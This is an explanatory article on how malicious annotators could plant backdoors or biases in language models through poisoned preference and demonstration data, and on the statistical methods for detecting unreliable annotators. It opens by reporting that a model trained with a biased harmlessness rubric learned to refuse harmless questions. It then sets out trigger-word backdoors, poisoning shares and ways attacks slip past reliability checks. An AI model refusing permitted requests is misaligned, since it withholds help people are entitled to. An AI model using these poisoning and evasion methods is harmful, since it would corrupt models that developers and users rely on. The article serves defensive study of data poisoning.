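In blind comparisons, human reviewers tended to prefer the biased rubrics to the originals. One rubric for harmlessness treated not engaging with a request as the safest response. That sounds cautious, but a model trained with it learned to refuse harmless questions. Another rubric favoured brevity, and a model trained with it gave one-token answers where a short explanation would have been more useful.

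A majority vote of three judge models reduced the largest loss of accuracy only from 27.9 points to 25.7, because all three used the same rubric. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark did not reduce that loss, although it cut a 9.5-point loss on helpfulness to 4.3. The bias also spread to the models that Ding and colleagues trained on the judge's labels. On the affected subjects, an independent judge preferred these models' answers to those of models trained with the original rubric only 40% to 42% of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that replacing a rubric does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

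This attack would be harder for an annotator than it was for the researchers, who used an automated search to test many versions of each rubric on samples from both datasets. Few annotators can run the developer's judge repeatedly. But a drop in accuracy is poor evidence of sabotage. When Ding and colleagues tuned rubrics only to do well on the benchmark, accuracy on the other set sometimes fell too, by as much as 4.7 points with their main judge.

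### Why the most informative work is the hardest to cross-check

Agreement checks rely on honest people often giving the same response. Two annotators who guess between two answers will agree half the time. Two people who each write 300 words will almost never produce the same text. If each text carries 600 bits, the chance of an exact match is one in 2⁶⁰⁰, so a mismatch is no evidence against either writer. The model can learn more from a demonstration because the annotator has so many choices, but this also makes word-for-word comparison between demonstrations useless.

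Collecting several demonstrations also costs more than collecting several comparisons. A developer who wants five opinions on a pair of answers pays for five short tasks, while one who wants five demonstrations of a legal memo pays lawyers to write five memos. All five memos might be honest and good while recommending different strategies.

Text leaves more evidence than a label. Anyone who knows enough to doubt a filing deadline in a memo can look it up, but a preference for the worse answer contains no claim to check. A developer can also break the memo into smaller questions, as a rubric does, and have several people answer them independently, so that their agreement is again evidence that the answers are right. But this covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. The annotator still decides which risks to mention first, which precedents to leave out and how confident the advice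 should sound.

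## How many annotators it takes to change a model

How much one task lets an annotator control is only half of their influence, and the other half is how many tasks they do. The *poisoned share* of a dataset, the fraction that somebody deliberately corrupted, is a simple product:

$$\text{poisoned share} = \text{contribution share} \times \text{fraction of own work corrupted}.$$

The share of the data that a group corrupts is the sum of each member's share of the work multiplied by the fraction of that work they corrupt. If 40 annotators divide the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the data, so two who corrupt everything they produce corrupt 5% of the total. With 1,000 annotators, it takes 50 to reach 5%. Annotators who corrupt everything are easier to catch, but if each corrupts only a fifth of their work, reaching 5% takes 10 people out of 40, or 250 out of 1,000.

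A handful of people could change a commercial model only if a few annotators supply much of the data, a small poisoned share is enough to alter the model's behavior, the corrupted items pass the developer's checks, and later training does not erase their effect.

### How unevenly annotators divide the work

Annotators rarely contribute equally. To train an early version of its assistant, Anthropic had workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chat with its models and choose between two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). That is an average of about 4% each, so the most prolific worker must have supplied at least that much, though the paper does not give individual shares. Anthropic's workforce also changed during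 the project, so the final dataset may be less concentrated.

Contributions were also uneven in a much larger volunteer project. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of 161,443 messages from more than 13,500 volunteers. A small number of "power users" wrote a significant proportion of the messages, and the project encouraged them with points and leaderboards. If all the volunteers had contributed equally, each would have written fewer than 12 messages, and corrupting 5% of the dataset would have taken about 675 people. Fewer power users could have corrupted the same share. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the values of these users are probably over-represented.

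Neither dataset came from a modern vendor, which could spread the work over thousands of people. A developer could also cap each annotator's contribution, as OpenAI capped the number of prompts it took from each customer. If each annotator could contribute at most 0.5% of the data, poisoning 5% of it would take at least ten annotators. But the cap would have to apply to each project separately, since a specialised project may employ only a few dozen people. It would also turn away the most productive of them, and would do little against one person with several accounts.

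### What poisoned share is enough

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator using Anthropic's data. Each annotator had written prompts and chosen between the replies, so an attacker would have controlled both the prompts and the labels. To plant a backdoor, they took about 42,500 comparisons about harm, added a secret word to some of the prompts and reversed their labels, so that the more harmful reply counted as better.

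Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer reply higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the trigger word was present. Poisoning 212 of the comparisons (0.5%) cut this to 42.5% when the word was present, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28%. Accuracy on prompts without the word stayed at about 74%, so a developer running the usual test would not have noticed the poisoning.

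Corrupting the chatbot took ten times as much poisoned data as misleading the reward model. After reinforcement learning, the chatbot obeyed the secret word only when the poisoned share reached 5%. A 3% share was enough if the attack covered a single topic, such as murder, or if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice. A model with 13 billion parameters was no harder to corrupt than one with 7 billion. Rando and Tramèr suspect that the training method tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

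They also suggest that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. That depends on how much of the work a single annotator does. Anthropic's first round of collection contained about 86,000 comparisons, roughly half of them about harm. Someone who supplied 4% of the total would have made about 3,400 comparisons, and the attack needed about 2,100. One prolific annotator could have carried out the attack alone if most of their work was about harm and nobody checked it.

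The table gives the number of annotators for each poisoned share. The first three columns of numbers assume that they corrupt all their work.

| Workforce | 0.5% poisoned | 3% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 5% poisoned, each corrupting a fifth of their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 equal annotators | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic's 20 most prolific, at 4% each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000 equal annotators | 5 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
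| 13,500 equal annotators | 68 | 405 | 675 | 3,375 |

An attacker who can write the answers doesn't need a secret trigger word. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added whole comparisons in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a target such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons to 349,000 from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to 44,000 from Anthropic (4.6%). They had the model write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest, and repeated this twice.

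An attack counted as successful if the desired mentions became more frequent over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of answers by the end. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks worked. In ten of the twelve attacks meant to produce praise, the model ended up praising the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the target. Criticism was harder to teach. The 1% figure for the Reddit data understates the attacker's role, because the planted answers also made up 5.1% of the demonstrations. An annotator who edits replies could carry out this attack, as could somebody with access to the delivery file, but an annotator who only chooses between supplied replies could not.

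The same share of poisoned data can have very different effects on different models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) inserted a target name into 3% of the preferred answers in the training data, added a short, common question to those prompts as a trigger, and trained 21 models on the result with direct preference optimization. Averaged over four targets, the trigger made Yi-1.5-9B name the target less than one percentage point more often, but it made Qwen-1.5-14B do so 82 points more often. Larger models were not consistently safer. Annotators usually do not know which model their data will train, so an attacker among them cannot work out in advance how many accomplices to recruit.

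Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For the model Llama-3-8B and the target Tesla, they fitted the formula

$$\log f = 143\,r - 7.4,$$

where *f* is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and *r* is the poisoned share. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. In a workforce of 40 equal annotators, one who corrupted everything would get Tesla into about 2% of answers, while two would get it into nearly 80%. The formula is unreliable at the top of the range. The equivalent one for Trump reaches an impossible 100% of answers at a poisoned share of 2.7% and keeps rising. But the general pattern matters for a developer, because an attack that has had almost no visible effect may be one accomplice short of a large one.

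### Whether the share or the number matters

If an attack must corrupt a fixed percentage of the data, it needs more people as the dataset grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that some attacks instead need roughly the same number of documents as the dataset grows. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, mixed with documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

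This result concerns pretraining, where annotators write little of the text, so the figure of 250 cannot be converted into a number of annotators. The researchers also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are more relevant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on demonstrations, some of which paired a harmful question and a trigger with a harmful answer. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned demonstrations and hardly at all on their share of the data.

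This is probably because most of the added data consisted of harmless questions with ordinary answers, which do not teach a model how to respond to a harmful question with a trigger. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' attack on answer length had to outweigh thousands of honest labels. More data should therefore dilute an attack on a general behavior much more than one that depends on a rare phrase.

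The number of annotators an attack needs depends on whether it must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of items. Suppose *N* annotators each produce *d* items. Poisoning a share *p* takes *pN* annotators who corrupt everything they produce, while poisoning *K* items takes *K/d* such annotators, however large *N* is. InstructGPT's annotators averaged about 320 demonstrations each, and Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack used 100 poisoned examples. If 100 were also enough for a larger dataset, one annotator could supply them whether the workforce numbered 40 or 10,000.

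For preference comparisons, it is unclear whether the share or the number of false labels matters more. Two studies, one by Rando and Tramèr and one by Fu and colleagues, varied the poisoned share within datasets of a fixed size, so the share and the number rose together. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, which they took as a sign that the share matters more. But repeating the same false labels is different from adding new ones. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to hold the number of false labels constant while adding honest comparisons, as Souly and colleagues did with demonstrations.

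### Random errors and chosen ones

Reward models can tolerate many false labels if the errors are random. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's dataset and measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. If 40 annotators labeled equal shares of the data, it would take about 7 who always chose the worse answer to halve the smaller model's margin, and about 13 to halve the larger model's. It would take twice as many who answered at random, because they would reverse only half of their labels.

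These figures are dozens of times larger than the 0.5% that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward model, but both results can be right. Honest labels on similar answers outweigh errors scattered over the whole dataset, but not errors attached to a secret word that only the attacker uses. Knowing that a reward model survives 10% random noise therefore helps a developer judge the risk from careless annotators, but is almost no help in judging the risk from a malicious one.

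Even without a secret word, an attacker does more damage by choosing which labels to reverse. Wu compared reversing the 30% of pairs whose answers had the closest scores with reversing the 30% whose scores were furthest apart. Reversing the close pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed which answer scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear ones. A human attacker could often recognise a close pair by reading it, and a false label on such a pair is the easiest to defend as an honest opinion.

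*Robust reward learning* tries to solve the problem during training by allowing for false labels. One common correction assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. If *L*<sub>recorded</sub> is the training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for the label as the annotator gave it, and *L*<sub>reversed</sub> is the loss for the opposite label, the program minimises

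$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When the errors are random, they cancel out on average, and the model learns what it would have learned from clean labels. The formula therefore works well against careless annotators and saboteurs who choose the worse answer indiscriminately. It does not help against an attacker who uses a secret word, because the labels are wrong every time the word appears and seldom otherwise. With ε set at 5%, the formula multiplies the loss for the attacker's label by 1.06 and subtracts 0.06 times the loss for the true label, which pushes the model slightly harder towards the false label.

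Fu and colleagues tested a method of this kind, rDPO, in attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness. The average attack score was 30.0 under ordinary direct preference optimization and 28.6 under rDPO. They describe rDPO as more vulnerable, but the two scores are about the same. IPO, a method designed to stop a model fitting its training data too closely, did somewhat better at 22.7. More elaborate methods allow the error rate to vary between comparisons, but as Wu points out, they still assume that the errors follow a pattern an algorithm can identify and correct.

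### Whether corrupted items survive the checks

Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked for hostile labels, an assumption with a real precedent at Anthropic. The company judged its most prolific annotators by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were and didn't filter them by how often they chose the right reply. An attacker who wrote varied, sophisticated conversations would have passed. Anthropic later found that its researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time on average, so a moderate number of false choices would not have stood out either.

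A secret word that appears in 2,000 prompts from one or two accounts is much easier to find than a false label, because a developer could count which phrases each annotator uses unusually often. An attacker could instead choose a phrase that honest people also type, but this weakens the attack. When Fu and colleagues used a common question as their main trigger, the poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla about 6 percentage points more often than a clean model. With some phrases that looked out of place in the conversation, the increase was over 90 points. The most effective triggers are therefore often the easiest to find by searching for odd phrases.

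An attacker who needs to corrupt more items is also more likely to get caught. Suppose each corrupted item has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the annotator, and the developer deletes everything an exposed annotator has submitted. Someone who needs 100 items has about a 90% chance of finishing undetected, while someone who needs 2,100 has a 12% chance. If ten people with no visible connection share the 2,100 items equally, each has about an 81% chance, so on average eight of the ten go undetected. The smallest group that could carry out an attack is therefore not the most likely to succeed. OpenAssistant let its moderators delete all of a user's messages, but a developer can do the same only if it records who produced each item.

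Asking annotators to confirm their own labels would reveal little tampering by somebody else. Wu asked 50 people to make 20 comparisons each. After four of these, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants did not point out the switch in 91% of these cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The experiment was small, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the manipulation at some point. Still, it suggests that most annotators would not object if an intruder changed their labels after submission. A written justification is also poor evidence that the annotator originally gave that label.

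Another option is to remove annotators who contradict themselves, but many honest people contradict themselves too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They also used a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and compared small panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the more consistent half. The majority's verdict differed on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it is unclear how these counts relate to the percentage.

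The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, so removing them made the labels stricter, though not necessarily better. The choice of annotators can therefore matter a great deal, but this change came from removing half the workforce, and it is not evidence that one or two people could have the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on either set of labels. Their filter would also be a weak defence against sabotage, because an attacker who follows a fixed rule can be more consistent than an honest person who is unsure.

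Filtering can also make a model worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that preceded InstructGPT, reports that attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate. A developer who discards unusual labels to stop a rare attacker loses accuracy on every project, including those with no attacker.

### Whether later training erases the effect

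Annotators' work enters near the end of training, so less training follows it than follows a poisoned web page. Reinforcement learning usually still comes afterward, and experiments have produced mixed results on whether it helps the attacker. It was the attacker's main obstacle in Rando and Tramèr's work, but it made most of the attacks stronger with each round in Baumgärtner and colleagues' work.

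The difference probably comes from how often the false preference applied. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward model favoured praise of a target in answer to any prompt, so the language model could earn a higher score for it throughout training. Rando and Tramèr's reward model favoured harmful answers only when the prompt contained the secret word, which appeared in no more than 10% of prompts. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer would reuse the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. With new prompts, the language model would rarely or never see the word during reinforcement learning, so it would have little chance to learn to answer it harmfully.

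Developers can make this step a better defence by getting demonstrations and comparisons from different people. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned language model's answers, it seldom picked answers with the planted mentions unless most of the answers contained them. They estimate from the pattern across their experiments that poisoning only the reward model would work if the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. For a rarer target, the attacker would need accomplices in both groups. Two people out of 40 might no longer be enough, even if they corrupted all their work.

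Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, and its rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

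Even if later training removes the effect of corrupted items from one model, the items remain in the dataset and can affect the next model trained on it. Anthropic published its 2022 comparisons, and Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Wu all trained models on them. Wu did so four years after the annotators had done the work.

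## Estimating each annotator's reliability from agreement

A developer that records who produced each label can look for corrupted work before training on it. It rarely knows the right answers in advance, but it can compare the answers of annotators who labelled the same items. Most simply, it can measure how often each annotator agrees with the others and flag anyone who agrees far less often than the rest.

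Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators mark 95% of texts as harmless without reading any of them. By chance they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the texts. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label, then

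$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Two annotators who read nothing score about 0, and two who agree perfectly score 1. OpenAI's annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. With two options, they would agree on roughly 50% by chance, so their kappa was about 0.46.

Kappa does not show which of two disagreeing annotators is wrong, and it counts agreement with a guesser as much as agreement with an expert. Both measures also miss people who corrupt only a little of their work. If an annotator who would normally agree with others 73% of the time reverses 5% of their labels, the rate falls to 70.7%. This drop would not stand out over 200 shared comparisons, where luck alone typically moves an honest annotator's rate by about three points. The drop would reach twice the typical variation only after about 1,500 shared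 comparisons.

### Estimating the answers and the annotators together

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for combining doctors' conflicting diagnoses. It was an early latent-truth model, which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's accuracy together, using only the annotators' answers. The model assumes that every item has a true label that nobody observes. It describes each annotator with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely they are to give each answer for each true label. A lenient annotator, for example, might recognise 98% of harmless texts but only 70% of harmful ones. The model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, so if one annotator misjudges a harmful text, the others are no more likely to misjudge it.

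With five possible labels, each annotator's table contains 20 free numbers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, and describes a simpler version in which each annotator has one accuracy for all labels. The example below uses the simpler version, with five annotators who make the same six comparisons between an answer A and an answer B.

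| Annotator | Choices on comparisons 1 to 6 | Average agreement with the others | Estimated accuracy after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A B A B A B | 58% | 67% | 90% |
| Ben | A B A B A B | 58% | 67% | 90% |
| Cleo | A B A B B B | 63% | 70% | 85% |
| Dev | A B B A B B | 54% | 63% | 57% |
| Eve | B A B A B A | 17% | 33% | 10% |

Dawid and Skene fitted their model by *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between estimating the annotators' accuracies and estimating the right answers. The procedure can start by using each answer's share of the votes as its probability. On comparison 5, three of the five annotators chose B, so B starts at 60% and A at 40%.

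The maximization step sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability of the answers they gave. Ana's six answers have probabilities of 80%, 80%, 60%, 60%, 40% and 80%, which average 67%. Eve's answers average 33%.

The expectation step uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each answer. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, a vote for A from someone with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of A by *a*/(1 − *a*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each annotator's vote has a weight of

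$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, 0.6 gives 0.41, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.1 gives −2.20. One annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 therefore outweighs five with an accuracy of 0.6. A vote for B from an annotator with a negative weight counts as evidence for A.

On comparison 5, Ana and Ben each add 0.69 to A, while Cleo and Dev add 0.85 and 0.55 to B. Eve also voted for B, but her weight is −0.69, so her vote adds 0.69 to A. The totals are 2.08 for A and 1.39 for B, so the probability of A rises from 40% to 66%, overturning the majority vote for B. A second maximization step then raises Ana's and Ben's accuracy to 90% and lowers Eve's to 10%. With these accuracies, the probability of A reaches 99%.

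Further rounds would push Ana and Ben towards 100% and Eve towards 0%, which is far too confident after six comparisons. One remedy is to start every annotator with an imaginary record, as Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) do in *Truth Inference at Scale*. If that record had seven right answers out of ten, Ana's six right answers would bring her total to 13 out of 16, or 81%.

Eve always chose the worse answer, which made Eve's votes as informative as Ana's. A saboteur who lies every time helps the developer, provided that the model has correctly estimated that their labels are wrong. Selective lying doesn't help, because the model still gives the saboteur's votes a large positive weight. If an annotator with 90% accuracy reverses a tenth of their labels, their overall accuracy is still 82%, which gives them a weight of 1.52, more than two-thirds of an honest colleague's. The model adds that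 weight to the wrong answer on the items the saboteur cares about.

### What later models add

Dawid and Skene's model gives an annotator the same accuracy on every item with the same true label. GLAD, a model from 2009, also estimates how easy each item is. If α is an annotator's ability and β is an item's ease, the probability of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}.$$

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when an item's ease is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. Accounting for ease avoids penalising honest people who receive hard items. But it also makes errors on those items weak evidence against anyone, which would help an attacker who reverses only close comparisons.

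MACE, from 2013, assumes that an annotator either gives the right answer or guesses according to a personal habit, such as favouring the first option. This fits people who click through a task, but it doesn't account for someone who knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one. MACE would treat Eve as a guesser and ignore Eve's votes instead of reversing them.

Expectation-maximization can also settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Spectral methods don't need a starting guess because they calculate labels or accuracies directly from patterns of agreement. For each pair of annotators, co-occurrence methods use how often the two gave each combination of labels to the same item. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods on three sets of labels from Mechanical Turk. The table gives the percentage of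 items each method labelled wrongly.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Dawid–Skene started from co-occurrences | A simple spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 49.1 |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 27.8 |
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 43.0 |

Estimating reliability helped on all three datasets, but the more complex starting point made almost no difference. The simple spectral method assumes that every annotator labels every item, whereas on RTE each annotator labelled only about 49 of the 800 items. Missing labels don't fully explain its poor results, because it also did worse than a majority vote on Bluebird, where every annotator labelled every item.

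Li and colleagues found that a majority vote beat most of the latent-truth models they tested across ten real datasets. They argue that researchers tend to study cases with three or fewer labels per item or many bad annotators, while real projects often collect at least five labels per item from mostly careful people. In such projects, the errors usually cancel out without any weighting.

Preference data for language models looks more like the difficult case, since developers often collect only one label per comparison. Dawid and Skene's model cannot estimate reliability from agreement when no two annotators label the same item. *End-to-end* methods partly get around this by training a network to predict the true label from the item's content while estimating each annotator's confusion matrix. In principle, these methods will assign low reliability to an annotator who consistently disagrees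 with others' choices on similar items, even if nobody else labeled the same ones.

### When the estimates can be trusted

Three annotators are enough to show how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose there are two possible labels and annotators 1 and 2 have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *g*₁₂ satisfies

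$$2g_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1).$$

The same holds for the other two pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the agreement rates are 74% for annotators 1 and 2, 66% for 1 and 3, and 62% for 2 and 3, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

so annotator 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. In the first case the other two have accuracies of 80% and 70%, and in the second they have 20% and 30%. The answers fit both solutions equally well. In the earlier table, likewise, Eve could have been right every time and Ana and Ben wrong every time.

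To break the tie, the developer has to assume that annotators on the whole do better than chance, or know that one particular annotator does. A developer who starts expectation-maximization from a majority vote is implicitly making the first assumption. If saboteurs outvoted honest annotators on most items, the algorithm would give the honest annotators negative weights.

The estimates also need enough overlap between annotators. If annotators 2 and 3 in the example shared only 100 items, their observed agreement would typically be off by about five percentage points. Depending on its direction, an error of that size would put annotator 1's accuracy at either 84% or an impossible figure above 100%. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, suggest assigning items so that every pair of annotators shares some. One well-trained annotator who overlaps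 with all the others can then be enough to identify everyone's confusion matrix, even if the developer does not know who that person is. Having 1,000 annotators label the same 100 items would guarantee the overlap, but it would require 100,000 labels.

Annotators who don't answer independently can do more damage to the estimates than a shortage of data. Suppose annotator 1 is 90% accurate, while annotators 2 and 3 are 70% accurate but paste in answers from the same chatbot. Annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other on every item and with annotator 1 on 66% of items. The equations then give estimated accuracies of 100% for annotators 2 and 3 and 66% for annotator 1, so the model gives the best annotator the least influence. Some models estimate which annotators tend to err together and treat each group as a single source. Colluding groups and people with false identities can create the same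 dependence on purpose.

### Tests for adversarial annotators

A guesser's answers do not depend on the truth, so their confusion matrix has the same answer probabilities for every true label. Someone who marks 70% of harmful texts and 70% of harmless ones as harmful provides no information about which texts are harmful. Developers can search for this pattern and remove the guessers. This search would not find Eve, because her answers depended entirely on the truth.

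*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) develops a test for annotators who try to corrupt the result and may be working together. Under Dawid and Skene's assumptions, a list of *K*² numbers is enough to describe an annotator when there are *K* possible labels. The expected agreement rate of two honest annotators is the sum of the products of the matching entries in their lists. Adversaries who coordinate usually agree with one another in ways that no such lists can reproduce.

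The method first collects the agreement rates for all pairs of annotators and removes isolated irregularities. It then divides the annotators into two clusters, so that each annotator's pattern of agreement can be written as a combination of the patterns of others in the same cluster. To decide which cluster is honest, the developer picks either the larger one or the one containing a person it trusts. The method combines the suspected adversaries' answers into a single additional voter, in case they contain useful information.

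This requires more than *K*² honest annotators, so at least five for two labels and ten for three. Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on 60 simulated annotators, each of whom labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items. The method identified almost all the adversaries when they gave the same wrong answer on some items and, unrealistically, the right answer on all the others. In a second test, adversaries made ordinary mistakes on those other items, as an honest annotator would. When 30% of the annotators behaved this way and corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one cluster and found no adversaries.

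That blind spot covers many attacks that would work on a reward model. Rando and Tramèr compromised one by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons. If 30% of annotators split the poisoned comparisons equally, each would need to corrupt less than 2% of their own labels.

### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model treats each comparison as a separate item, so it doesn't use the fact that an answer that beats a strong rival is probably strong itself. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, combines annotator reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. If the answers have scores *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*, and σ(*x*) stands for 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), an annotator with reliability η prefers A with probability

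$$\eta\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 gives random choices, and 0 describes someone who always reverses their preference. If two answers' scores differ by 2, an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses the better answer 80% of the time, compared with 88% for a fully reliable one. The method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the reliabilities. Fitting both at once can be unstable, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes adding a "virtual annotator" to stabilize the reliability estimates.

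Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that Crowd-BT needs some comparisons with known answers to set its starting reliabilities, and they propose a method that does not. Their method multiplies the gap between the scores of A and B by the annotator's competence β, which runs from −1 for an adversary to 1 for an ideal annotator, so the probability that the annotator prefers A is σ(β(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*)).

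The two formulas describe different kinds of error. An annotator with a Crowd-BT reliability of 0.9 still chooses wrongly about 10% of the time when one answer is far better than the other, which could describe someone who sometimes misreads the instructions. In the other formula, an annotator with a competence of 0.5 makes fewer errors as the gap grows, until they are rare, which better describes someone who misses subtle differences. Neither formula describes an attacker who judges clear pairs honestly and reverses the close ones. This attacker might just look less discerning, but Wu found that reversing the closest pairs nearly eliminated a reward model's margin.

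Shejole and colleagues tested several methods on 250,249 judgements about which of two people looked older. The organisers had already removed annotators who failed easy test questions. A plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.2% for the best method that estimated annotator reliability. The researchers then added simulated annotators who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen or reversed the right answer, until they made up 44% of all annotators. The plain model's accuracy dropped substantially, while the methods that estimated reliability stayed much more accurate.

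This is good evidence that such models can cope with large numbers of blatant cheats, but weaker evidence about how they would handle preference data for language models. Each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, which gave the method plenty of data for estimating the photograph's score. A language model's answer may appear in only one comparison, so its score has to come from a reward model that reads the text. Shejole and colleagues leave combining their method with a reward model to future work.

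### When there is no right answer

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise, where annotators make mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where people reasonably want different things. Whether a long answer is better than a short one, for example, can depend on who is reading. A latent-truth model treats both noise and ambiguity as error because it assumes that each item has one true label, as a photographed person has one true age. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise argues that traditional quality checks do not carry over to preference data, because annotators differ and no item has a known true label.

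Suppose 70% of annotators prefer concise answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. Half the comparisons depend on length, and on these everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time. The other half depend on factual accuracy, and everyone judges these correctly 90% of the time. A model that treats the majority's taste as the truth will estimate the minority's accuracy as 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, or 50%, and give them a weight of 0. They then have no influence on the factual comparisons, even though they judge these as well as the majority does. If length decided three-quarters of the comparisons, their estimated accuracy would fall to 30% and their weight to −0.85, and the model would count their honest votes for detail as evidence for brevity.

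A developer can set a minimum weight so that dissenters' labels are not ignored or reversed. Li and colleagues recommend settings for their model that guarantee every annotator a weight of at least 1, while someone with a 10% error rate gets about 10. The minimum protects a consistent liar in the same way. A developer could also estimate reliability separately for each subject, which would preserve the minority's influence on factual questions. That would require more overlap between annotators, and it would still not show whether unusual labels on a single subject came from conviction or sabotage.

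Honest annotators also rate inconsistently, which makes low reliability scores even harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models, and on about a third in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

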